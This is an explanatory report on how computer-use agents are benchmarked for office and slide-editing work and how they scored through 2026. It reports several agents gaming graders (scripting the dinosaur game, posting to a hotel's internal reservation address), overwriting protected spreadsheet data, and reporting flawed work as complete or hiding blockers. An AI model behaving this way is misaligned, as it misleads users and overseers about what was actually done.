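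Some of the disagreements were small. In one task, the agent was supposed to replace two images with text placeholders. The sample deck had no images left but was missing one of the two pieces of text. The annotator considered this significant progress, but the rubric score was 0.45, and 0.5 would have counted as agreement. The samples were also small. If annotators made at most one deck per category for each task, the 44% and 62% come from at most 27 and 26 decks, respectively.

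Even so, a partial score on one task is only a rough measure of how much the agent got done, and an agent that scores 0.6 hasn't necessarily done more than one that scores 0.4. Averages over all 120 tasks are more reliable because scoring errors in opposite directions cancel out, unless the rubrics consistently give too much credit to one kind of unfinished work and one agent produces more of it. Small differences in average partial scores are therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

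The validation was also limited because the annotators who made the sample decks had worked on the benchmark and designed each deck to fit a category. Real agents' failures may not fit the categories so neatly. The team later fixed the problems it found in the 30 sampled rubrics, so those should be more accurate than the results suggest, but the rubrics for the other 90 tasks may have similar problems.

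The rubrics for 61 tasks rely partly on a model judge, which gave nearly the same scores when it graded the same attempts five times. The choice of judge affects the scores more. Claude 4 Sonnet was the regular judge, even for its own attempts. When GPT-4.1 graded those attempts instead, the scores differed by 0.1 on average. That figure doesn't show whether Claude scored its own attempts too high. If all the differences went in the same direction, they would change Claude's overall average by about 0.05, slightly more than its lead over OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview.

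### Success rates and partial scores

Partial scores and completion rates can rank agents differently. In *OSWorld 2.0*, when agents could make several tool calls per step, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% to 48.9%) but completed fewer of the tasks (13.0% to 18.2%).

The partial score is more useful to someone who plans to check and finish the agent's work, while the success rate is more useful to someone who wants to send the deck straight to a client. But a partial score of 0.9 doesn't mean the agent saved 90% of the user's time, because finding one wrong figure in a 30-slide deck could take more time than the agent saved.

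Success is a very strict standard when a task has many checkpoints, because the agent must pass all of them. OSWorld 2.0 tasks have an average of 27.25. An agent that independently passed each of 27 checkpoints 95% of the time would pass all of them only about 25% of the time. Grader errors compound in the same way. If the grader wrongly rejected correct work at each checkpoint 1% of the time, about 24% of perfect attempts would fail.

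This is a good reason to limit how much a benchmark depends on model judges. In *OSWorld 2.0*, model judges contribute 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of the score for any one task. The rest comes from programs that check files and other concrete results. The judges answer specific yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall grade.

The team tested four possible judges on three situations from each of 20 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which became the regular judge, agreed with people on 98.5% of the checkpoints, and the other three agreed on 93% to 95%. All four were generally better at judging text than images, so these figures may be too high for questions about how a slide looks.

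### Loopholes and false negatives

Like some of OSWorld's graders, a check can be so lenient that it leaves a loophole or so strict that it rejects good work. Fixing one problem can create the other.

Gandhi and colleagues found a loophole in the draft rubric for a task to rearrange a slide into three columns. The draft checked only whether the slide used PowerPoint's "Three Content" layout, so an agent could choose the layout, leave everything in one column and pass. The annotators added checks for the columns' content. The yellow-lettering check still looks lenient, because the judge answers yes if at least some of the text now has blue highlighting. An agent that highlighted a single word could pass it, though another part of the rubric might catch the error.

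Other draft checks were too strict. One used code to verify that a slide's background was light blue, and could fail over small differences in colour. The final rubric has a vision model look at the slide instead. This accepts more shades of blue, but the model may see something that isn't there. In another task, the agent had to put suitable emojis beside different social classes. A human annotator considered the sample deck perfect, but the judge mistook a farmer for a king and objected to a king representing a classless society. It also criticised the positions of the emojis. The rubric gave the deck 0.5, which counted as a failure.

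As part of OSWorld 2.0's search for loopholes, coding agents wrote tests that checked whether an agent could earn credit by changing files, browser storage or project data without doing the task. Some grading problems remained. A task built around Chrome's dinosaur game was supposed to test whether an agent could react to a moving image, but the grader only had the final score, so GPT-5.5 passed by adding a script that read the screen and pressed the keys. In the visa task, Claude Opus 4.7 dealt with the missing money correctly but lost credit because the grader didn't recognise an equivalent form of a correct answer.

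*OSWorld 2.0* also labels attempts in which a mismatch with the grader or the environment may have contributed to the failure. It applies this label to 46 of GPT-5.5's 108 attempts and 43 of Opus 4.7's. The label covers expired website sessions and other technical faults as well as grading errors, so these counts don't measure how often the graders were wrong. But the label is common enough that some of the reported failures probably weren't the agents' fault.

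For some tasks, OSWorld 2.0 also checks whether the agent has caused harm by damaging documents, leaking passwords or filling the disk. It reports these results separately from the task score, so an agent can score well and still do serious harm. The harm is easy to see as long as people who quote the score also quote the safety results.

### One judge for the instructions, another for the look

Each task in PPTArena, the slide-editing benchmark, comes with a reference deck and a written description of the desired result. For the 80 tasks based on real decks, people made each reference deck by hand, which usually took more than two hours. Two model judges split the grading. One rates how well the agent followed the instructions, using a structured list of differences between the files. The other rates visual quality from pictures of the slides, in batches of five.

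The list of differences helps the judge catch mistakes that are easy to overlook in a picture, such as putting the right text on the wrong slide. Adding the list lowered the average instruction-following score for PPTArena's own agent from 3.76 to 2.36. This suggests that a judge working only from pictures misses a lot, although the lower score isn't necessarily more accurate.

Even when a benchmark uses two judges, they may favour their own company's product. PPTArena repeated its evaluation with a different model in both judging roles. GPT-5 gave ChatGPT's slides a higher visual score than those from Google's Gemini CLI (2.22 to 1.98), while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored Gemini CLI's slides higher (2.15 to 2.03). These differences are small enough to be chance, and PPTArena's own agent came first with both models, but the order of close competitors depends on the judge.

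### Can models judge slide design?

Several studies from 2026 compare model judges with people, and their results vary widely. In *PresentBench*, a model and a group of people ranked the same five decks. The model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.258 with the people's rankings, far below the 0.664 among the people. *AeSlides* (2026), a paper on training models to produce better layouts, found a correlation of 0.22 between GPT-5.2's scores and human scores. GPT-5.2 also tended to rate slides too highly, and the paper concludes that such scores are unsuitable for evaluating slides.

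*TASTE* (2026) tested models on graphic design more generally by having them pick which of two designs professional designers preferred. The best scored 0.543, while guessing would score about 0.5. The models tested were open vision-language models and specialised image-rating programs, so the strongest commercial models might have done better.

*InfoVis* (2026), which presents a model that generates slides as images, reports much better results. GPT-4.1, an older model than GPT-5.2, agreed with human rankings on 91% of pairs of slides made from text descriptions. The choice of slides probably explains part of this high agreement. The comparison included OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and smaller open models, so many pairs may have differed greatly in quality. It also left out pairs that either the people or GPT-4.1 rated as equal. Telling a good slide from a bad one is easier than ranking five decent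 decks, which is what comparing leading agents usually requires.

More specific questions may help. *PresentBench* reports that its detailed rubric matches human rankings more closely than a model's overall ranking does. *ReDeck* also splits the evaluation into separate questions. Its judge agreed with people least on aesthetics, where Krippendorff's alpha was 0.57 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). That is moderate agreement, measured on only ten test items.

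Asking a model judge a specific question won't help if it can't detect the flaw. *ImagenWorld* (2026), a study of generated images, found that its model judge agreed fairly well with people about overall aesthetic quality but scored unreadable text and misaligned layouts too leniently. Both are serious faults on a slide. Code can catch some of these faults without a model, for example by using the coordinates of two text boxes to check whether they overlap.

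Researchers sometimes check their results by adding a second model judge. In *SLIDEFORGE* (2026), a paper on a slide-editing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the new agent first on six of seven measures of restyling, and Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked it first on all seven. Their agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on one model's preferences, but people might still disagree, because both models could overlook the same flaws.

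Model judges are still used despite these doubts. *Beyond Code and Pixels* (2026), a paper on generating editable decks, uses GPT-5.6 Terra to grade each deck without telling it which system made the deck, a sensible precaution against favouritism. The judge receives the assignment, the text of the deck and a single image showing all the slides. It gives separate scores for visual expressiveness, instruction following and content, and flags serious defects on each slide. Putting every slide into one image may be a weakness, because a misaligned text box is harder to spot when the slide is small.

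## Must the agent work through the screen?

A PowerPoint deck in the .pptx format is a compressed folder that includes one text file for each slide. An agent with code tools, meaning ways of changing files by running programs, can edit those text files without opening PowerPoint or using the graphical interface.

### One edit, two routes

One of PPT-Eval's easy tasks is to centre the title on slide 4. Through the interface, an agent might do it like this:

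1. It clicks slide 4 in the column of thumbnails.
2. It clicks the title and then the edge of the title's box, so that the next command applies to all the text inside.
3. It clicks the button for centred text.
4. It checks the result in a new screenshot. PowerPoint's web version saves the change automatically.

With code tools, the agent could instead write a short program using python-pptx, a free library for editing PowerPoint files:

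```python
from pptx import Presentation
from pptx.enum.text import PP_ALIGN

deck = Presentation("deck.pptx")
title = deck.slides[3].shapes.title
for paragraph in title.text_frame.paragraphs:
    paragraph.alignment = PP_ALIGN.CENTER
deck.save("deck.pptx")
```

Python counts from zero, so slide 4 is `slides[3]`. An agent that wrote `slides[4]` instead would centre the title on slide 5, as a misplaced click might.

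Both routes leave the same alignment setting in the file, so only the trajectory shows which one the agent took. A grader that inspects only the result, as PPT-Eval's does, can't distinguish between them.

### How much of a benchmark a script can do

Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In one, the user wants to use the command line to force a frozen word processor to quit. In another 30% of tasks, scripts can replace much of the clicking. For example, a user wants to fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value of the cell above. The agent has to find out which spreadsheet is open, but a few lines of Python can do the rest.

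Withholding code tools doesn't reliably keep an agent working through the screen. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install openpyxl, a library for editing spreadsheets, in a setup that gave it no code tools.

*Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) tested how far an agent can get this way. It placed coding agents inside OSWorld's virtual machine and gave them the task instructions but no special method for controlling the interface. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 54.0% of tasks, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 49.9%. An audit of the results raised these figures to 71.8% and 68.5%. The same two models score about 78% when they work from the screen. An agent can therefore get a respectable OSWorld score with little skill at using a mouse.

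*OSWorld 2.0* was meant to focus on the interface, but the agents it tested often avoided it. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its activity to code, files and direct requests to programs. Opus 4.7 divided its activity more evenly, with about 37% on this kind of work and the same share on the interface. Across 216 attempts, the two models bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks.

*Computer use is far from solved* (Steelman Labs, 2026) reports that in the hotel-booking task with the drifting advertisement, GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found the internal address that receives reservations and sent one there directly. A reservation made this way is no evidence that an agent can cope with a moving screen.

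### Which route works better?

PPT-Eval offers a direct comparison for decks. Gandhi and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 through the interface and also through Claude Code, with a "skill" from Anthropic, a folder of instructions and scripts for handling PowerPoint files:

| Tasks | Success, interface | Success, code | Partial score, interface | Partial score, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | 45% | 62% | 0.57 | 0.81 |
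| Easy | 56% | 80% | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Medium | 38% | 63% | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Hard | 35% | 30% | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Code did much better on the easy and medium tasks. On the hard ones, the interface led by only one or two tasks out of 30, and code had the higher partial score. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though. The interface agents had at most 30 steps, and Opus used an average of 25.5 on the hard tasks, so the limit probably cut some attempts short. The code agent also had a guide written for PowerPoint files.

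The code agent struggled to link the word "HSC" to slide 1, to apply a new theme while keeping the greenish backgrounds, and to insert a SmartArt graphic (one of PowerPoint's ready-made diagrams) showing the accounting equation. For each task, at least one interface agent succeeded. PowerPoint stores links, themes and SmartArt in the file, so a program could in principle write them, but the common libraries support them poorly. A person or an interface agent can choose SmartArt from a menu and let PowerPoint generate the complicated part.

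Working through code can also keep an agent from seeing how a slide looks. Taylor (2026), in *AI Could Do Anything. Then It Met PowerPoint*, describes this at Every, a media and consulting company. Anthropic's skill contained 59 files, including 16 Python scripts, yet Claude still couldn't reliably predict where text would wrap or pictures would overlap. Taylor had Claude adapt the skill to a client's template and compare its decks with the client's own over eight rounds, until Claude rated its version better than the original. When Taylor opened one of Claude's decks, slides were out of place, text overlapped and several headshots had the wrong names. Claude had been using code that checked only the decks' content. This is one company's experience, but the same could happen to any agent that edits a deck without looking at images of it.

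In *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ran 52 tasks in Word, Excel and PowerPoint both through a browser and with code tools. It gave the code agents a way to view images. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher with code. They already scored 97% or 98% in the browser, which left little room for a larger gain, so the small difference doesn't show that the two methods would work equally well on harder tasks.

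The difference in cost was much larger. An attempt by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra cost $0.17 in the browser and $0.087 with code. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $2.90 and $0.94, so one pass through all 52 tasks with Opus would cost about $151 in the browser and $49 with code. On a separate set of longer banking tasks, using code cut the cost by about 80% for Terra and 90% for GPT-6 Luna.

Agents that used the graphical interface did better in another study, *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave them and command-line agents the same 440 desktop tasks, starting states and graders. The best graphical agent, running GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent completed 48.2%, even though it ran the newer GPT-5.5. The gap was wider on presentation tasks, at 78.1% to 46.9%, but judging from the percentages, there were only 32 of them.

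The result probably differed mainly because these agents couldn't write their own scripts to change files. They had to use a fixed set of commands for each program, and those commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the graders' checks. When the researchers had a model repair the commands, success rose to 69.3% overall and 65.6% on presentations. The model could see the graders' requirements as it made the repairs, so these figures are better treated as an upper limit. Still, they show that much of the original gap came from missing commands.

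Letting an agent script freely doesn't always reverse the result. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a command-line agent that could write Python passed fewer tasks than the interface agents on a set of 343 tasks chosen to suit both. Zhou and colleagues took their tasks from this benchmark, so the two studies aren't independent.

Whether commands or the screen work better depends largely on the program. Command agents could build a four-page diagram in draw.io by adding the pages, shapes and connectors directly, while interface agents ran out of steps. In the audio editor Audacity, the commands for creating labels didn't work reliably, but interface agents added four chapter labels through the menus. Code suits PowerPoint files well because they have a published format and mature libraries.

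The difference in success may also be shrinking as agents get better at using the screen. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) compared the same models working through an interface and through text commands, and success differed by at most four points in each of four competitions. The tasks involved navigating buildings and marking objects in videos, so the results are only indirect evidence about office work.

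Code has a more consistent advantage in speed. In *OpenComputer*, the command-line agent took 141 seconds per task, against 288 and 622 for two interface agents. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the best command agent took 188 seconds, against 456 for the best interface agent.

### What should a score mean?

Someone who asks for a centred title probably doesn't care whether the agent clicked a button to centre it. On this view, any route to the result should count, and a cheaper one is better. *CLI-Anything* (2026), which presents the command sets that Zhou and colleagues tested, goes further and argues that clicking is the wrong way for agents to use software, and that programs should offer them stable commands and clearly structured output.

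Shortcuts through scripts can damage parts of the result that the user cares about but the grader doesn't check. GPT-5.5, for example, overwrote a protected row in a purchase-order spreadsheet and, in another case, supplied fixed images where the user needed an editable animation. A good grader can catch both errors, so these cases are reasons to grade more carefully, not to ban scripts. *ClawGUI* (2026) objects that users can't watch or interrupt work done through commands, which better grading wouldn't fix. Someone watching an agent move boxes around a slide can stop it before it ruins the layout.

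Others, including Steelman Labs, hold that a test of computer use should require agents to work through the interface. Steelman Labs has a commercial interest in the answer because it builds models that operate interfaces. It points out that some work can only be done through the interface, and that bypassing it can have side effects because the software was not designed to be used that way.

Some of the company's other claims are weaker. It writes that agents bypassed most OSWorld 2.0 tasks, but the figure in the benchmark's own analysis is about a third. It also expects skilled clicking to be cheaper than working around the interface. Artificial Analysis found the opposite for office files, but there the agent could edit a file in a familiar format. Working out how a hotel's website handles reservations may well take an agent more effort than a few clicks.

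The point about access has support beyond Steelman Labs. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes old software in finance and healthcare, industrial control systems and many closed programs that can be used only through the screen. An agent that can only write scripts would be of little use with such programs. The survey also cites an estimate from a 2018 source that 60% to 80% of companies' workflows are behind graphical interfaces, though the share may be quite different now.

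PowerPoint can be scripted, so forbidding scripts in a test of how well an agent makes decks removes a method that a sensible user would want it to have. A screen-only deck test makes more sense as a stand-in for closed software, where the agent would have to work by finding controls, dragging objects and checking the result on the screen.

### Fixing the tools or reporting them

To measure skill with the interface, a benchmark has to block other ways of doing the task. Artificial Analysis gave its browser agents no document text, no accessibility tree and no direct access to files. Microsoft's web programs also draw much of their interface as a picture, so an agent can't read a spreadsheet's cells from the page's code. Zhou and colleagues used written instructions to keep agents to their assigned method, which is less secure because an agent can disobey instructions.

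Preventing agents from bypassing the graphical interface would be harder in OSWorld. An agent can open a terminal with just a mouse and keyboard, and some of the tasks are supposed to use one. The designers would have to either block the terminal and remove those tasks, or read the trajectories and report the tasks that agents completed through the graphical interface separately.

A benchmark that scores finished work can let agents use any method, as long as its designers state this. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists two such benchmarks: Agents' Last Exam, with more than 1,000 professional tasks that agents can approach through the interface or a terminal, and WeaveBench, with 114 tasks that combine clicking, commands, code and browsing. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that only 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam list graphical software as the main tool, so a high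 score could come mostly from skills other than operating that software.

Comparing results obtained under different rules can be misleading. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) openly states that its system attempts OSWorld 2.0 with both interface actions and direct shell commands, whereas the main official results typically use interface actions alone. A reader who saw only the scores could mistake the benefit of extra tools for a better model. The system's evaluation also used a different model as judge and simulated user, which could affect the scores too.

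Even a label like "interface only" can mislead, because the agents in the official OSWorld 2.0 runs could type commands into a terminal window. A breakdown of what the agents did, like the one in *OSWorld 2.0*, is more informative than a list of permitted tools.

It is most useful to run the same model on the same tasks with and without code tools, and publish both scores with their costs. A consulting firm choosing an assistant for its decks could then look at the score with code tools, and a hospital with a closed records system could look at the score without them. The instructions need care, however. Some of Artificial Analysis's tasks named an action in the interface, such as cutting with Ctrl+X, and Artificial Analysis left that wording unchanged for the code agents. Zhou and colleagues rewrote their instructions to describe only the desired result, so that neither kind of agent received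 directions meant for the other.

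## How well do agents do office work now?

By late 2026, the best agents made very few mistakes on short, clearly specified edits to office files. They completed about a third of the workflows that take a person an hour or two, and got partway through many others. Results on professional assignments varied more because the standard for acceptable work differs from test to test.

### Short, clearly specified edits

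In December 2026, Artificial Analysis published the results of its test of agents in Word, Excel and PowerPoint for the web. In each of the 52 tasks, an agent gets a short brief and some Office files in a real OneDrive folder. It can take screenshots, click, type, scroll and switch tabs, and can send several of these actions in one call. Most tasks allow 120 turns, plus 50 more if the agent has to deliver a second file, and the time limit is two hours.

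A program then checks the saved file item by item and gives partial credit. The firm's example is a small spreadsheet of supplies that has a total for May but none for June. The task is to fill in the June total in cell C5 and save the file. The agent has to read 130, 52 and 18 from the screen, add them and enter 200. The program checks that C5 contains 200 and that the other cells haven't changed.

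GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98% at their maximum reasoning setting, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. These are average partial scores, so they don't show how many tasks the agents completed in full.

The top models lost most of their missing points on just two tasks, called Memorial Cards and Music Charts, which both involve following a drawn line. Opus earned about half the available credit on these two and 100% on the other 50. GPT-6.1 Sol, in fourth place, scored 99.5% on the other 50, so the order of the top four depends almost entirely on how well they follow lines.

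Artificial Analysis tried to make the test harder by revising tasks until a model failed, removing shortcuts and expanding the parts that had caused failures. None of this produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use. The benchmark was saturated before its release, so the firm published its findings instead.

Five models, including Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. In 2024, misplaced clicks were among PC Agent's main weaknesses. The best agents have largely overcome this problem on ordinary office software that waits for the user.

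The results on OSWorld's short desktop tasks are similar. Aggarwal and colleagues tested 56 combinations of model and settings on 50 of these tasks, chosen to keep agents' scores and rankings close to those on a larger set. GPT-6 Astra at a very high reasoning setting and Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low one both averaged 91.6%, counting partial credit. Gemini cost $0.11 per task and Astra $0.71. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, matched Astra's score at a slightly lower setting but took 4.4 times as long.

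Success rates on the full OSWorld benchmark are nearly as high. The top score on Yutori's list in August was 90.2%, which may leave little room for real improvement because many of the tasks are faulty.

### When agents report work as done

Artificial Analysis audited the errors of seven models and found that misreading the screen caused 48% to 100% of lost points, depending on the model. This kind of mistake is hard for an agent to notice. If a receipt shows $1,846 and the agent reads $1,864, it will enter $1,864, check the cell and find the number it expected, so it would have to look at the receipt again to catch the error.

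Agents rarely warned users about flaws in their work. The prompt told them to finish once they believed the work was complete. They lost points on 400 of the attempts they finished, and in 349 of these they reported the work as done and mentioned no limitation. They gave a warning in only the other 51, or about one in eight.

The 400 attempts include only those that lost points, so the seven-in-eight figure is not the share of all success reports that are false. Opus 5.5 made no mistakes on 50 of the 52 tasks, so any success it reported on those was real. Weaker models probably contributed most of the 400. But a rare error can cause serious problems if nothing flags it, and people may check less carefully when an agent is nearly always right.

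Running the task again only partly helps. For four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the lost points were on items the model got wrong on every attempt. A user who sees different totals from two attempts knows to check the source, but has no reason to check if both attempts misread the same figure in the same way.

An agent can also fail to report an obstacle it runs into. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models, released in November 2026, did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, for example by not mentioning that a file was missing. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception". Better instructions can help in these cases because the agent has already come across the information the user needs, which isn't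 true when it misreads a number.

### Long workflows

In June 2026, *OSWorld 2.0* reported that its best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks in full and had an average partial score of 54.8%. Both figures have since risen. These are some of the results that Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmarks, listed in late November:

| Model or agent | Who ran the test | Success rate | Partial score | Conditions |
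|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's designers | 20.6% | 54.8% | June 2026, 500 steps |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% | 500 steps |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% | 500 steps |
| Sai | Simular, its developer | 28.3% | 73.0% | $15.70 per task |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% | August release of the benchmark |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release, with modified tasks and grading |
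| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not listed | 72.6% | Offline subset of the August release |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Not listed | 69.2% | Offline subset, best of three runs |

The clearest evidence of progress is that Opus 5 completed about 50% more tasks than Opus 4.8. Both models ran at maximum effort, with several tool calls allowed per step and a limit of 500 steps. Neither result comes from Anthropic, and Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, doesn't make either model.

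Fable 5.1's success rate is about twice the best rate from June, but Anthropic changed some of the tasks and grading for that run, so part of the increase may come from an easier test. Those changes are presumably why Steel.dev names Muse Spark's 32.0%, rather than Fable 5.1's result, as the best success rate it has tracked.

The partial scores from OpenAI and Google cover only the offline subset. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on that subset and about 63% in other runs, so the subset may be slightly easier. But OpenAI reported 70.2% for Opus 5 on the subset, close to the 70.6% in Anthropic's own test. Snorkel's 68.3% for Opus 5 is also close to Anthropic's figure, which suggests Anthropic's result wasn't greatly inflated.

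Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November, were not on the list, so the results for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are the closest indication of what the newest models can do on these tasks.

The choice of metric affects which agent appears to be ahead. Simular's Sai has a partial score six points higher than Muse Spark's, but Muse Spark completed more tasks. Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because it separates them better, while Epoch AI charts the success rate, so readers of the two sites could disagree about which of these two agents is better.

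Scores also depend on how many steps an agent is allowed. On Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 has a partial score of 20.3% with 150 steps and 49.1% with 500. GPT-5.5 only goes from 46.7% to 49.5%, so its large lead over Claude at 150 steps almost disappears at 500. Yutori's own agent, Navigator n2, rises from 45.5% to 65.2%, but most of those figures come from the company itself.

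A high score on short tasks is a poor guide to performance on long ones. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 with the same agent program, kind of virtual machine and metric. At low reasoning effort, it averaged 91.6% on OSWorld's short tasks and 35.3% on OSWorld 2.0's long ones. Medium effort made no difference on the short tasks but raised the score on the long ones to 59.9%. High effort added only another 0.2 points and cost 72% more.

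In the same study, GPT-6 Astra averaged 76.9% on 52 OSWorld 2.0 tasks and took about 21 minutes per task. The human median on the full benchmark was about 1.6 hours. When Astra launched in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could use spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). The timings support this for long tasks, if finishing quickly counts even when part of the work is missing or wrong. The difference is smaller on short OSWorld tasks, where Astra averaged about 90 seconds at low effort and the median person took about two minutes.

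OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a longer time for OSWorld 2.0, roughly 40 minutes per task, estimated by simulating delays. By the same method, GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored lower. The newer model was both faster and more accurate, whichever time estimate is closer to ordinary use.

Agents do much better on OSWorld-Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on the tasks with at least four applications, about four times its success rate on OSWorld 2.0, so the number of applications can't explain the difference. OSWorld-Pro has about nine subgoals per task, against 27 checkpoints in OSWorld 2.0, so agents have fewer chances to miss a detail. Its model judge may also grade more leniently.

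### Slide decks

PPT-Eval, the main benchmark of slide editing, tested models from 2025. People who hadn't helped build it completed 80% of its tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 completed 45% through the interface. The model trailed by at least 32 percentage points on easy tasks as well as on medium and hard ones. PPTArena found in 2025 that agents struggled with changes affecting a whole deck.

More recent results on presentations are considerably higher. An agent running GPT-5.4 completed 78.1% of the small set of presentation tasks in Zhou and colleagues' study. Artificial Analysis's 98% covers PowerPoint, Word and Excel together, and the comparable partial score for Opus 4.5 on PPT-Eval is 57%. The tasks differ, and PPT-Eval had a much tighter step limit, but a late-2026 model would probably still do far better on it than Opus 4.5 did.

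Agents still made errors with exact settings in the benchmark based on China's office proficiency exam. Making a deck for a company with a strict template would expose the same weakness. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra follows users' templates and the conventions of their fields more closely, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The article gives no score for slides, so it isn't clear how much the new model has improved at making them.

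To test whether an agent can decide what a deck should say, an evaluation has to give it a body of source material and judge the finished deck as a whole. Even a perfect score on editing tasks would not demonstrate this ability.

### Professional assignments

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* tests agents on 91 tasks from four imaginary projects, each lasting several weeks. The agent works through each project in order, using some of the project's thousands of files to produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Graders use a rubric to check the facts and requirements, and compare pairs of results for the quality of their analysis and presentation.

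The comparisons produce Elo ratings, as used in chess. The difference between two agents' ratings predicts how often one agent's work will win against the other's. An agent rated 100 points higher should win about 64% of the time. The ratings can show which agent makes better decks, but not whether either agent's decks are good enough to send to a client.

The same limitation probably applies to GDPval-AA v2, another test of knowledge work. Vellum, a company that sells AI software, reproduces the scores from Anthropic's launch of Fable 5.1: 1,853 points for Fable 5.1, 1,824 for Opus 5 and 1,711 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Vellum describes these as rubric scores and puts Fable's lead over Opus at 1.6%, but earlier versions of the test used Elo ratings. If v2 does too, that percentage has no useful meaning, and the 29-point lead would mean that Fable's work wins about 54% of comparisons with Opus's. It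 would win about 69% against GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Other tests set a fixed standard. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, agents answer quantitative questions from spreadsheets and documents. They attempt each of the 80 tasks five times, and a task counts as solved only if all five answers are correct, because a business that hands its analysis to an agent needs the right answer every time. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, solving 50 tasks (62.5%).

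Astra's failures seem quite consistent. It wasn't among the top three models on single attempts, and the third-best scored 70.5%, so Astra's average can't be higher than that. At least 88% of its correct answers must therefore have come from tasks it solved all five times. Models in the office test also often repeated the same errors.

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged them by the standards it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. Another Epoch researcher had earlier tried to automate tasks from his own job, and the AI failed all of them.

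Epoch ran the test again when the next models came out. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models she tested met the employee standard. The two results are compatible because a report can satisfy two-thirds of a rubric and still need so much correction that a manager wouldn't accept it from an employee. But Epoch's tasks reflect the needs of one research organisation, and a company with more routine work might be satisfied sooner.

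The Remote Labor Index, which is broader still, tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%.

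Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also scored 98% on short office edits. Many freelance projects are nothing like editing a spreadsheet, so differences in length and quality standards don't fully explain the gap. Still, someone who saw only the 98% would badly overestimate how well these models could complete paid freelance work. The freelance score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, so the remaining gap may not last.

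Scores have also improved on Agents' Last Exam, the benchmark of professional tasks that lets agents choose their tools. Steelman Labs reported a best result of 26.2% in July 2026. In November, according to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI also said that GPT-6.2 Astra's run cost 5% as much as Fable's, and noted that Fable's result excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

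### "Solved" and "far from solved"

Computer use was "far from solved" in July 2026, according to Steelman Labs. In December, Artificial Analysis called browser-based office work "solved". The models had improved in between, but the two claims also rest on very different tests:

| | "Far from solved" | "Solved" |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | OSWorld 2.0 | Artificial Analysis's office test |
| Date of results | June 2026 | December 2026 |
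| Tasks | 108 long workflows across programs and websites | 52 short edits in Word, Excel and PowerPoint |
| Tools | A whole desktop, including a terminal | A browser, seen through screenshots |
| Grader | Programs, with some model judges | Programs only |
| Metric | Success rate | Average partial score |
| Best result | 20.6% | 98% |

GPT-6 Astra was tested on both benchmarks, so we can roughly estimate how much each difference between them contributes to the gap in scores. Opus 4.8's June result is 20.6% by success rate but 54.8% by partial score. Astra's partial score is 72.6%, though that covers only the offline subset. The remaining gap of about 25 points is between Astra's score on long workflows and its score on short office edits. The largest part of the apparent disagreement, about 34 points, therefore comes from how the benchmarks count unfinished work. These shares would change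 somewhat if the differences were accounted for in another order.

Both ways of counting are valid. An expense claim is of little use until the university accepts it, while a spreadsheet with 19 of 20 corrections made can still be useful.

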